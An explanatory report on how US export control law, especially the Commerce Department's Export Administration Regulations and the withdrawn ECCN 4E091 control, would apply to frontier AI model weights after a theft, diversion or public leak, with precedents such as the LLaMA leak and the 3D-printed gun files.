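# Export Controls on AI Model Weights After a Theft or Leak

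## Export controls, model weights and the ways weights escape

Export controls are government rules on sending goods, software and technical knowledge to foreign countries and foreign people. In the United States, the Commerce Department runs the controls on commercial products that also have military uses, and its AI controls have so far applied mainly to chips and other hardware. In January 2025 it also wrote a control on the files that hold the most advanced AI models, but it never enforced it. In June 2026 it imposed a license requirement on one developer, Anthropic, by letter, and on 19 November 2026 it formally removed the January 2025 control.

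Both measures addressed developers that still decided who could have their models. Developers lose that control if a foreign intelligence service steals the files or a leak puts them on a download site. The department must then work out what it can still forbid, and to whom, which depends largely on how the files got out.

### Why nobody can take a copy back

A trained AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. During training, computers adjust the weights repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. Afterwards the weights stay fixed, and the model uses them to process each user's input. Developers store the weights as files that anyone with access can copy.

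*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) singles out model weights as the thing to protect because they contain the result of the data, research and, above all, computing that make AI development expensive. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs but still needs computers to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together. RAND expects the architecture to be harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might infer it from the structure of the files.

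A model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, takes up one terabyte if its developer stores each parameter in one byte. That size is realistic, since RAND describes frontier models, the most capable of their time, as reaching terabytes. One terabyte fits on a portable drive and takes a little over two hours to move over a connection that carries one gigabit per second. A security team that watches outgoing traffic has a fair chance of noticing a transfer of that size, which is one reason RAND thinks theft of weights is easier to prevent than theft of, say, an architecture that an engineer can memorize.

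Someone who steals model weights has a complete working copy, while the developer still has the original and so may not know about the theft. Police who recover a drive with the weights on it cannot tell how many other copies exist, so the recovery may not end the theft. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports on a language model from Meta in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

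The loss is greatest for closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private and let customers use the model only over the internet. (Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model.) A developer that runs the model on machines it controls can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), stolen closed weights would pose risks like those of open-weight models, but potentially without any of the mitigations, and closed models are on average more capable.

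A recent lapse at Anthropic helps show why possession of the weights matters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported in August 2026 that the company's classifiers, programs that stop its models from helping with biological weapons, did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges there in that time. This was a serious failure, but nobody took the weights, so Anthropic could end it by switching the filters on, which it could not do for a copy of the weights on someone else's computer.

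Distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's outputs, is also not theft in this sense, because it copies the other model's abilities without taking its weights.

### A system of asking first

Three departments share control over what leaves the United States. The State Department licenses weapons, and the Treasury runs financial sanctions. The Commerce Department covers dual-use items, which are commercial products and know-how that also have military, terrorist or similar applications. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, or EAR (Cremean, 2025, *AI Export Controls*).

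The EAR cover four kinds of movement, and the one-terabyte file can make all of them:

- An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. Sending the file from a server in Virginia to one in Frankfurt is an export, and so is carrying the drive onto a plane.
- A reexport is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another, as when the Frankfurt server passes the file to Dubai.
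- An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. The file may never leave Germany, but a German university has handed it to a German arms maker.
- A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The EAR treat it as an export to that person's home country. Permanent residents and recognized refugees do not count as foreign persons here, but an engineer on a work visa does, so a developer may need a license before it gives one of its own employees access.

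Whether any of these movements needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the purpose. BIS lists controlled items on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In January 2025, BIS created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced closed-weight models. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, as opposed to equipment (A) or software (D). Each entry gives the reasons for control, and a chart shows the countries for which those reasons require a license.

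Most products are not on any export control list. If the EAR apply to them at all, they fall into a residual category called EAR99, and exporters can usually ship them without a license. But an exporter still needs a license to send EAR99 items to an embargoed country, to certain named foreign parties, or for uses such as building missiles. Cremean stresses that unlisted American items remain subject to these controls on recipients and uses, which people who think of export control as a list tend to miss. This matters for weights, which have had no entry of their own since BIS removed 4E091.

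An export that requires a license may still be allowed. The EAR contain license exceptions, which let an exporter proceed without applying if it meets set conditions, for example for some temporary shipments or for exports to close allies. Where no exception fits, the exporter applies for a license, and BIS decides together with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. BIS often states in the rules how it will review applications. It may review them case by case, with no presumed outcome, or under a presumption of denial, which means it will refuse unless the applicant shows a strong reason not to. Few companies bother to apply when there is a presumption of denial.

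The licensing system depends on exporters who want to stay within the law. An exporter classifies the item, checks the customer, files the application and keeps the records because it can be identified and has a business to lose. BIS has no checkpoint that every file must pass through on its way abroad. The system works fairly well for chips because they are physical, only a few firms make the good ones, and a smuggler needs a steady supply. With the one-terabyte file, a single unlicensed transmission is enough to defeat the control. A hacker who copies the file from Virginia to a server abroad has exported it, since sending it out of the country is an export, but no hacker applies for a license. The government can forbid the act and punish it later, but it can't count on the license requirement to stop a hacker as it can with a company that has lawyers.

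### Theft, leak and diversion

Weights can escape in several ways, and for the purposes of export law three situations differ enough to need separate treatment.

**A foreign state steals a copy and keeps it secret.** The state is the only holder and has strong reasons to hide the theft and keep the file from others. The developer may learn of the theft late or never. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers last years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public. The hard part for Commerce is finding out who has the file. Once it knows, it has a specific target, which will need a great many chips to use the model widely.

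If someone posts a copy publicly, the theft becomes public knowledge, and within hours thousands of people may hold the weights, most of whom had no part in the theft. Enforcement then has no single target, and RAND concludes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is publicly available. The law also becomes less certain. The EAR exclude most unclassified technology and software that is available to the public without restriction, but a thief's upload may or may not count as making the weights available in that sense.

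**A copy lawfully held abroad is diverted.** A developer may install its model in a foreign data center, or let a customer run it on the customer's own machines, which RAND lists as one of the five environments in which developers must protect weights. The holder then passes the file to an unauthorized party. This comes closest to what the export system was built for, because there is a known exporter, a contract with a named recipient and perhaps a license with conditions, and the diversion is a reexport or an in-country transfer by somebody whom BIS can identify. It is also the case where a developer's own precautions help least. RAND warns that a less secure extra copy undoes good security everywhere else, and a copy on a customer's premises can easily be less secure.

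A secret theft or a diversion can turn into a public leak. A customer's employee can post a diverted copy, and a state that has stolen a model can lose control of it or decide to publish it. A public file cannot become secret again, so a government that learns of a secret theft still has reason to keep the number of holders small.

### How exposed the weights are

Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025, though it mentions other breaches at leading AI companies, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems. Reuters wrote on 1 October 2026 that few cases of weight theft are known, a slightly different claim. How the law would treat such a theft must therefore be inferred from related cases, such as leaks, smuggled chips and stolen trade secrets.

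Representative Ro Khanna wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to ask for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights, and for an account of their defenses, according to Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of a Reuters story. Khanna represents Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China. He believes that a theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI with a click, and that a theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters. Khanna had to ask for this information by letter, which suggests that even Congress knows little about such attempts and is a reason to doubt that the short list of known thefts is complete.

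Another theft may have involved weights. Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, spent a year studying data center security and heard from officials and operators about an attack on a top American company's AI data center in which the attackers stole intellectual property. TIME's *Exclusive Report*, which describes the attack, identifies neither the company nor what was taken.

Better evidence exists on how well the companies could resist. RAND's 2024 report defined five security levels by the attacker that a system can likely stop. The lowest two cover amateurs and opportunistic professionals. The levels above them are the ones at issue for frontier models:

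| Level | Whom the system can likely stop | Some of what RAND's benchmark requires |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Staff reach the weights only through software that hinders copying; two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
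| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (RAND says only that one could "plausibly" claim this) | Weights stored on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

The hardware at level 4 limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the file. If the limit is one megabyte per second in total, stealing a one-terabyte file takes more than eleven days instead of two hours.

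On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. According to the Reuters account in Daily Sabah, the newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, told the Financial Times on the record that neither was fully at level 3. In an August risk report, Anthropic had conceded that its protections would not suffice against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods, and said that in its view no leading developer had reached the required level. Both statements appear in Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. Gupta takes the rating to mean that the companies can deter criminals and are weak only against states. That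 is a generous reading of "at or just below", since RAND regards insiders as one of the biggest risks to a system that has reached only level 2.

RAND said its benchmarks were a guide, not a standard for certification, so a "level 3" rating is a reviewer's judgment. Its experts agreed closely on what the lower levels require but hardly at all on the upper ones. Some thought the level 3 measures would withstand every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

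Some of the missing security measures Rosen lists, such as cutting systems off from outside networks and giving fewer employees access to the weights, would slow the work of improving the models. Some security improvements also take years to build. In 2024 RAND judged level 5 to be out of reach for anyone. According to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements drawn up with AI laboratories and government partners, work on the buildings and hardware has to start now to keep level 5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Until level 5 is reached, a determined state can probably defeat the defenses around the most capable models, and the Commerce Department has to plan for a theft that license requirements don't prevent.

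## Does export law still cover stolen or leaked weights?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may still have authority over a model's weights after a thief copies them and the developer loses control of them. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to items as well as to the companies that ship them, so BIS can keep authority over a stolen file as it moves from one country to the next. Lawyers call an item under this authority "subject to the EAR". Under Part 734 of the regulations, *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, an item can be subject to the EAR without needing a license for anything. Some other rule, such as an entry on the control list or a ban on a named recipient, has to impose the license requirement.

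BIS's authority over a copy that stays secret is fairly secure. It becomes doubtful when somebody posts the copy for anyone to download.

### Software, technology or neither

The EAR cover commodities, software and technology. A weights file is not a physical good, so the EAR cover it only if it is software or technology. BIS excludes from the EAR any information that falls outside its definition of technology. A defendant who could show that weights are neither software nor technology would have a complete defense.

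In part 772 of the EAR, BIS defines software as one or more programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can carry out. Weights fit this definition awkwardly. The file is a long table of numbers, and the instructions for multiplying a user's input by those numbers sit in a separate, short program, which suggests that the weights are data the program reads. But nearly the same program will run a model that writes recipes and a model that helps design a pathogen, and the difference in what they do comes from the weights. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) describes weights as working mainly as machine-readable instructions. The paper is about free speech, but if that description is right, it is also the best argument for calling weights software.

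The EAR defines technology broadly, as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item. An article in Lawfare on the June 2026 letters to Anthropic argues that the definition may even cover a model's outputs, if someone needs them to develop or use a controlled item such as equipment for cyberattacks. Weights are information in the ordinary sense, and nobody can use the trained model without them. BIS took this view in January 2025 when it classified weights under E, the letter for technology. Cremean finds that courts usually defer to the government on export decisions, so BIS could probably classify weights the same way again and win in court.

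Whether weights count as software or technology matters most for insider theft. The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code, which people write and read, but not object code, which machines run. If weights are software, they look far more like object code, and a developer could give them to a foreign engineer in California without exporting anything. If they are technology, the same act is an export to the engineer's home country. An insider theft would then break the rules in California, provided a license requirement applied, instead of only when the file left the country.

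No court appears to have ruled on the classification of weights. The argument that they are neither software nor technology seems unlikely to succeed because BIS defines technology so broadly, but a defendant would risk little by making it.

### A copy that has gone abroad

BIS claims authority over everything in the United States and over all US-origin items "wherever located". Part 734 has no exception for stolen goods and no time limit, and it applies regardless of who owns the item. If a hacker copies the one-terabyte file from Virginia to Frankfurt and a buyer then takes it to Dubai, it remains subject to the EAR in both places.

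The EAR applies to everything in the United States, including goods in transit between two foreign countries. A French company's stolen weights are therefore subject to the EAR while they are on a server in Virginia, regardless of where the company trained them.

Origin is harder to establish when an American developer trains a model overseas, for example with engineers in London and San Francisco and computers in the Gulf. Part 734 does not define what makes such weights American. Until November 2026, BIS could rely instead on a foreign direct product rule for model weights. The rule covered weights made outside the United States, whatever their destination, if they met the description in ECCN 4E091 and came from a facility with certain advanced chips that were themselves subject to the EAR. It applied only to weights in 4E091, so it has covered nothing since BIS removed that entry. For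 a theft from a foreign data center, BIS would now have to argue from the company's nationality, the place where staff designed the model, and the source of the code, which is a weaker claim than the one it has over a file copied from Virginia.

### The thief as exporter, and the victim

A hacker who transfers stolen weights from Virginia to another country is the exporter, because the legal definition of "export" covers taking an item abroad "in any manner" and requires neither a sale nor the owner's consent.

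BIS has also written rules that apply more directly to intruders. A person who uses "access information", which includes passwords and decryption keys, to release controlled technology or software needs the same authorization as an exporter, even if he releases it only to himself. Someone who gives away a password, knowing that the recipient will use it for an unauthorized release, needs that authorization too. An employee who sells login details to a foreign intelligence service is therefore subject to these rules even if he never touches the weights.

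All this depends on whether the weights themselves require a license. The rules on passwords apply only to the extent that an ordinary transfer would need authorization. A thief may break hacking and trade secret laws but no export rule if the weights are EAR99, the residual category, and he sends them to a country without an embargo and to nobody on a restricted list. This is probably the largest gap left by the removal of 4E091. BIS still has jurisdiction over the weights and could impose a license requirement on the next transfer.

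Encryption complicates the question of when a thief exports the weights. BIS does not count it as an export to send unclassified software or technology under strong end-to-end encryption, as long as nobody intentionally stores it in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS wrote this rule for companies that keep their files in the cloud, but it allows the sender and the recipient to be the same person. A thief could therefore encrypt the file, send it to his own server in Germany and argue that he has not yet exported anything. That argument fails once he decrypts the file, because decryption is a release and needs authorization. Investigators may therefore need evidence of the decryption as well as the encrypted transfer. Similarly, a thief who takes only an encrypted copy and never gets the key has not obtained a release of the weights.

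To penalize a company whose weights were stolen, BIS must show that the company did something the regulations prohibit. Part 772 defines an exporter as the person in the United States with the authority to determine and control the sending of an item abroad, and a hacked developer did not decide to send its weights anywhere. Companies still worry because BIS can impose civil penalties without proving intent.

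For some encryption software, BIS treats merely making the program available for transfer abroad as an export, unless the person doing so takes "precautions adequate to prevent unauthorized transfer". BIS has written no similar duty to protect weights, so a developer does not violate the EAR simply by having poor security. BIS could borrow the encryption wording if it wanted to hold developers responsible for their security.

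A developer's main legal risk is that it may have given weights to foreign staff without a license it needed, or broken the security conditions of a license it held. Under part 734, an inspection by foreign staff is a release only if it reveals the technology to them, so an engineer who had permission to open the file but never did has not received it.

After the theft, Section 764.2 of the EAR also forbids anyone to store, use, transport, finance or service the file if they know that somebody exported it in violation of the regulations. A cloud company that discovers a stolen copy on its machines can't simply keep hosting it. But the ban again applies only if there was an earlier violation, and so an earlier license requirement.

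### Copies altered abroad

Most people who steal or download weights change them before using them. The two most common changes are quantization, which rounds each number to save memory, and fine-tuning, which is further training on a relatively small set of examples. Quantizing the one-terabyte file from one byte per parameter to half a byte cuts it to 500 gigabytes. This also changes the file's digital fingerprint, so a search for exact copies will not find it.

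BIS directly addressed altered weights only in a note to its foreign direct product rule for weights. The note covered foreign-produced weights that someone had "further trained or modified", including by fine-tuning or quantization. It went out of use with 4E091. An older principle remains in section 770.3 of the EAR, under which American technology keeps its US origin even when someone abroad redraws it, consults it or mixes it with technology from elsewhere. A quantized copy is an easy case under that principle because it contains only rounded versions of the original US weights.

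A fine-tuned copy contains some foreign work, so its holder might invoke the *de minimis* rules. These exempt a foreign-made product from the EAR if controlled American content makes up no more than 25 percent of its value, or 10 percent for a few destinations such as Iran and North Korea.

If *U* is the value of the American weights and *F* is the value of the work added abroad, the American share is *U* / (*U* + *F*). The share falls to 25 percent when *F* is three times *U*, and to 10 percent when *F* is nine times *U*. Suppose the weights are worth $78 million, the reported cost of training GPT-4, and the thief spends $1 million on fine-tuning. The American share is then almost 99 percent. The thief would have to add work worth $234 million to reach the 25 percent limit and $702 million to reach the 10 percent limit. Training cost is only a stand-in for value, because BIS looks to market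 prices and a stolen closed model has no market price.

The de minimis calculation protects BIS's authority only while the weights are controlled, because American content counts only if it would itself need a license for the destination. EAR99 weights need no license for most countries, so they would count as zero there, and a holder abroad could claim that even light fine-tuning had turned the model into a foreign product outside the EAR. BIS could reply that a lightly tuned copy is still the American product. That is the better reading, but the regulations contain no test for how much change makes a new product.

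A distilled model is trained on the original's outputs and contains none of its weights, so BIS has a weaker basis for controlling it. BIS would have to treat those outputs as American technology and trace them into the new model.

### When somebody posts the file

BIS does not regulate most things the public can already get. The current rule, *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), excludes unclassified technology and software that someone has made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Examples include subscriptions that anyone may buy, libraries open to the public, and posting on public internet sites.

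The exclusion for published information covers only unclassified material, so the government could avoid it by classifying the weights, but only in a narrow set of cases. Under the executive order on classification, the government can classify information that it owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. Weights made under a Defense Department contract might qualify, but those of an ordinary commercial model would not.

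Section 734.7 does not state whether the person who posts the file must have the right to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considered this when it revised the definition. According to its *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), a commenter on the draft pointed out that the definition did not seem to deal with information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. BIS agreed but made no change in response, adding only that other laws and regulations address such cases.

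One can read that exchange to mean that any public posting counts, whoever does it. The definition depends on what the public can get, and BIS declined to add a condition about who supplied it. In the same document, one commenter called internet posting a "loophole" and another warned of deliberate abuse, but BIS still confirmed that published technology and software are not subject to the EAR. It also stated that copyright does not keep a work from counting as published, so a developer can't rely on copyright alone to keep a leaked file subject to the EAR.

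The State Department's handling of the same subject supports this reading. On the day BIS published its own draft, the State Department proposed that technical data on weapons should not count as public if released without government authorization. Thirty commenters wrote to BIS to oppose that provision, and BIS replied that its own definition had no equivalent. Because BIS knew of this authorization requirement and did not adopt one, it would be in a weak position to claim later that its rule had always included one.

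The other reading is that posting counts only if the poster had authority to release the file. Its supporters can argue from BIS's own answer that if the definition does not address unauthorized posting, it does not exclude the stolen file either, so the file remains subject to the EAR. They can add that BIS ruled out copyright as a relevant restriction but did not mention trade secrecy or a contract that forbids passing the file on. A stolen closed model carries both restrictions. And if any posting counts, a thief can end the government's authority over an item by posting it, which is an odd result for a system meant to protect national security.

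The reading that any posting counts seems more likely to prevail, especially in a case against someone who only downloaded the file. The wording favors it, and judges are reluctant to punish people under a rule whose drafters admitted that it did not address their situation. The thief is in a different position if he first sent the weights to a server abroad and posted them a week later. He exported them before they could count as published, and the later posting does not undo that export.

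The answer also depends on how public the posting is. A file that a criminal group offers to the highest bidder, or shares in a forum open only to members it approves, is not available to the public. A 2026 essay on the Harvard Law Review blog called section 734.7 a "plausible out" for Anthropic after the June letter. The exclusion may help a company whose models the public can use, but customers of a model that runs on the developer's servers never receive the weights, so the weights remain unpublished.

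If a stolen model does count as published, BIS loses its power over the file, but American chips remain subject to the EAR and section 744.6 still forbids Americans to support certain foreign weapons programs. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of a model once it is published, but argues that export controls can still work if the government applies them at the right chokepoints.

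### Meta's LLaMA, 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights to researchers who applied for them, under a license that barred commercial use. On 3 March a user of the message board 4chan posted a link to the files on BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others. Someone proposed on Meta's public code page that the company add the link to its instructions to save bandwidth.

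The files then spread too quickly for a licensing office to keep up. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Bulgaria, released llama.cpp, a program that ran a quantized version of the smallest model on a laptop. Three days later a Stanford group announced Alpaca, a version of that model fine-tuned for less than $600. At the end of the month another group announced Vicuna, and later distributed only the differences between its weights and Meta's, to respect Meta's license. Anyone who had the original weights could add the differences back and recover the full model. BIS may find it hard to decide how to treat such a file, because it contains none of the original weights and is useless without them. If the file came from a controlled model, Section 770.3 would probably cover it, because it was made from American technology.

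Meta sent copyright takedown notices to sites that hosted the weights or tools for downloading them, including GitHub and Hugging Face, and kept its application process running. The notices removed some copies but not those on BitTorrent, which no single host can delete. In June Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, criticizing how little Meta had done to restrict the release. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download, so the dispute over the first version mattered much less.

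No BIS action over the leak has become public, and the agency had no obvious basis for one. In 2023 the control list had no entry for model weights, so the files were presumably EAR99 and most transfers needed no license. Once the files were on a public site, BIS would also have had to overcome its own exclusion for published material. It was even arguable whether the models were of US origin, since much of the team that built them worked in Paris.

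The LLaMA leak is weak evidence about how BIS would react to a more dangerous model, because many researchers already had the weights lawfully and few people, if any, thought the models could help build a weapon. The leak does show how little time BIS would have to act. People were using altered versions within ten days, and any rule BIS wrote after the posting would have applied to a file thousands of people already had.

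### The 3D-printed gun files

The government has tried once before to use export law against a file that was already online. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, posted files for 3D printing the Liberator, a mostly plastic single-shot pistol. On 8 May the State Department sent a letter asking Wilson to take down ten sets of files while it decided whether they were technical data under its weapons rules. If they were, posting them for foreigners to download would need a license. Wilson complied. By then people had downloaded the files about 100,000 times, according to press reports, and copies stayed up on The Pirate Bay and other file-sharing sites.

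Defense Distributed sued in 2015 on free-speech and other constitutional grounds. The district court refused to suspend the State Department's restrictions during the case, and the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld that refusal 2–1 in 2016. The majority held that, for the time being, the public interest in national security outweighed the harm to the group, but it did not decide whether the restrictions violated the First Amendment. Judge Edith Jones dissented, viewing the restrictions as an unlawful restraint on speech.

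In 2018 the Trump administration settled with Defense Distributed. The State Department agreed to let the group publish the files and paid almost $40,000 toward its costs. Several states immediately sued, and on 31 July a federal judge in Seattle, Robert Lasnik, blocked the release, but Defense Distributed had posted files a few days earlier. In November 2019 Lasnik set aside the State Department's decision because it had not adequately explained its change of position.

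In January 2020 the administration moved most civilian firearms from the State Department's weapons list to the Commerce Department's control list. Under Commerce's ordinary rule, files for making guns would then have stopped being subject to the EAR as soon as someone posted them. The exclusion for published material in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) had a single exception, for certain encryption software. BIS therefore added another, paragraph (c), which keeps software and technology for making a firearm, or its frame or receiver, subject to the EAR when someone posts them online in a form "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. An April 2024 amendment updated the paragraph, which now refers to four ECCNs for firearms.

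Another federal judge in Seattle, Richard A. Jones, blocked the transfer of the gun files to Commerce in March 2020. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted his order in April 2021 because Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions, not because it approved of the policy. Commerce has been responsible for the files since then.

Paragraph (c) gave BIS a basis for acting against people it could find, mainly American publishers who would rather apply for a license or check their users than face penalties. Defense Distributed later offered its files to people in the United States behind identity checks. The rule did not remove any copies from the internet, and anonymous uploaders and foreign sites did not have the same reason to change what they did.

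### An exception for stolen weights

BIS could write a similar paragraph for model weights. A workable version might keep weights under a stated ECCN subject to the EAR when someone makes them public without the developer's authorization. That would settle the question of unauthorized posting, which BIS left open in 2016. It would not affect developers who choose to publish their own models, and so would avoid a conflict with the open-weight community, whose models BIS had already exempted from 4E091.

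The exception would do little unless BIS also created the ECCN. The gun-file exception could refer to existing entries on the control list, whereas weights have no entry. If weights remained EAR99, the exception would keep them subject to the EAR, but most transfers would not require a license. It would still matter for transfers to recipients BIS had named.

BIS limited the gun exception to files that a machine can use with no further work, which leaves out drawings that a gunsmith would have to interpret. That test would do little to narrow a rule on weights, since nearly every weights file is ready to load. BIS would need a different limit, such as one based on the computing power used in training or the results of tests for dangerous abilities.

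BIS could probably write the rule quickly, because ECRA exempts it from the usual duty to seek public comment first. But allies might not follow. According to BIS, its 2016 definition of "published" was substantially the same as the wording adopted by the main multilateral export control groups. These include the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate controls on dual-use goods. If only the United States made an exception to that definition, a leaked model would still be controlled under US law but not, for example, under German law.

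Copies already online would stay online, as the gun files did. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* argues that controls on open models are especially easy to evade through digital theft or intermediaries, and that argument is stronger once thousands of people hold a copy. The exception could still change the behavior of large American hosting sites and cloud companies, which have lawyers and can search for known files. Most people who want a leaked model will look there before BitTorrent. The exception would work best in the first hours, before fine-tuned and quantized versions make the file harder to recognize, so BIS would need the text ready before a leak.

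A control on leaked weights would also apply to people the government does not want to punish. Security researchers in different countries who study a leaked model together to find out what it can do would need a license to exchange the file. BIS would have to exempt them or accept that the control slows research into the model's dangers.

### The First Amendment

A license requirement for weights means that people need the government's permission before sharing information. American courts call this kind of rule a prior restraint when the information is speech, and that is when they are most hostile to it. *Gov't hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026), from the free-speech newsletter The Eternally Radical Idea, described the June 2026 controls as a prior restraint or a licensing system, under which Anthropic needs government approval to operate "expressive systems".

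One argument for treating weights as speech is that language models are models of expressive activity. An essay in Lawfare contends that this gives them a clear claim to count as "pure speech". Any regulation would then face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means. The essay concedes that the point is contestable and that AI systems are not beyond regulation.

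Earlier disputes over encryption give the objection some support. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects the source code of encryption programs because programmers use it to exchange ideas. By the same reasoning, Rozenshtein distinguishes weights from source code and rejects a general right to distribute them, because nobody reads weights to learn what another person thinks. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

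Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position. It argues that a model's outputs are not best seen as messages from one human to another, since a chatbot can offer an opinion that its user and everyone at its developer reject. Weights and outputs may still raise some First Amendment issues, so a court could strike down some laws about them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit took a similar approach to a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. It accepted that the code was speech but allowed the government to restrict what the code did, under a less demanding test than strict scrutiny. Controls on dangerous weights would fit that approach well if BIS aimed them at what the models can do and not at the opinions they express.

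Theft strengthens the government's case against the thief, who has no constitutional right to steal a file in order to publish it, but it helps much less against everyone else. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded phone call about a labor dispute, because he had not made the recording and the call concerned a public issue. People who repost leaked weights would cite the case, though model weights are very different from a conversation about a public issue.

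A California case over the same kind of DVD program is a closer parallel. In 2003 the state's supreme court held, in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*, that an order against posting a trade secret could be consistent with the First Amendment. In 2004 a lower court still threw out the order, because the program had already spread so widely that it was no longer a secret. A judge might likewise decide that a leaked model had spread too widely to protect, even if he thought weights were not speech.

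Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any system for licensing them still include First Amendment protections. There is a strong practical reason to include them. If BIS imposes a control during an emergency and a court suspends it a week later, the government loses the control when it matters most. The protections are clear standards, prompt decisions, review by a court, and the burden of proof on the government. They are familiar from film censorship cases, above all *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* applies them to AI licensing.

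ECRA makes the third of these hard to provide. Congress exempted decisions under the act from the law that ordinarily lets people challenge federal agencies in court, and the Ninth Circuit relied on a similar bar in the gun case. Someone who is refused a license can appeal within the Commerce Department and bring a constitutional claim, but has no ordinary way to have a judge review whether the refusal was reasonable. BIS could not change that by regulation, but it could set short deadlines for its own decisions and limit the control to models that meet a published test, which would give a court fewer reasons to intervene.

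## The January 2025 control on model weights and its removal

BIS has put model weights on the control list only once. The entry, ECCN 4E091, was a small part of BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which lawyers call the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule was 41 pages long and mostly about chips. BIS issued it on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and published it in the Federal Register on 15 January. It took effect immediately, but exporters had until 15 May to comply. On 12–13 May BIS announced that it would not enforce it, and on 19 November 2026 BIS formally removed the rule. BIS never enforced the control on weights, which stayed in the regulations for 22 months.

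The risk of theft was one of BIS's main reasons for writing the rule. It argued that sending an advanced model to any foreign country raises the risk of theft or diversion, even if the recipient has passed a government check and the country is an ally with good export controls. Chinese companies had already used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips. BIS considered the risk greater for weights, because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere instantly. It also wanted time to understand the dangers of each new generation of models before copies spread around the world. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet released with the rule, added the economic aims of keeping the technology from moving offshore and having the rest of the world build on American systems.

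BIS required a license for exports to every country but exempted the transfers it considered safe. It accepted that American developers may need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well.

### Which models the entry covered

ECCN 4E091 covered the weights of closed-weight models trained with 10^26 or more operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication or addition). Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip at the time, can do about 10^15 operations per second at full speed, so 10,000 H100s running at that speed would need almost four months to reach the threshold. Developers had to count later training, such as fine-tuning, as well as the main training run, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. BIS did not believe that any existing model met the test in January 2025, but it expected the most advanced ones to do so soon.

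BIS set the threshold that high because it thought the risks were most acute at the frontier, and because ECRA directs it to focus controls on core technologies that could pose a serious threat. It wanted to leave the vast majority of AI technology uncontrolled. Computing power was a reasonable way to identify frontier models because leading developers had been using several times more of it each year for their largest models. A developer also knows how much it used before it exports anything, whereas dangerous abilities only show up in testing, and testers can miss them.

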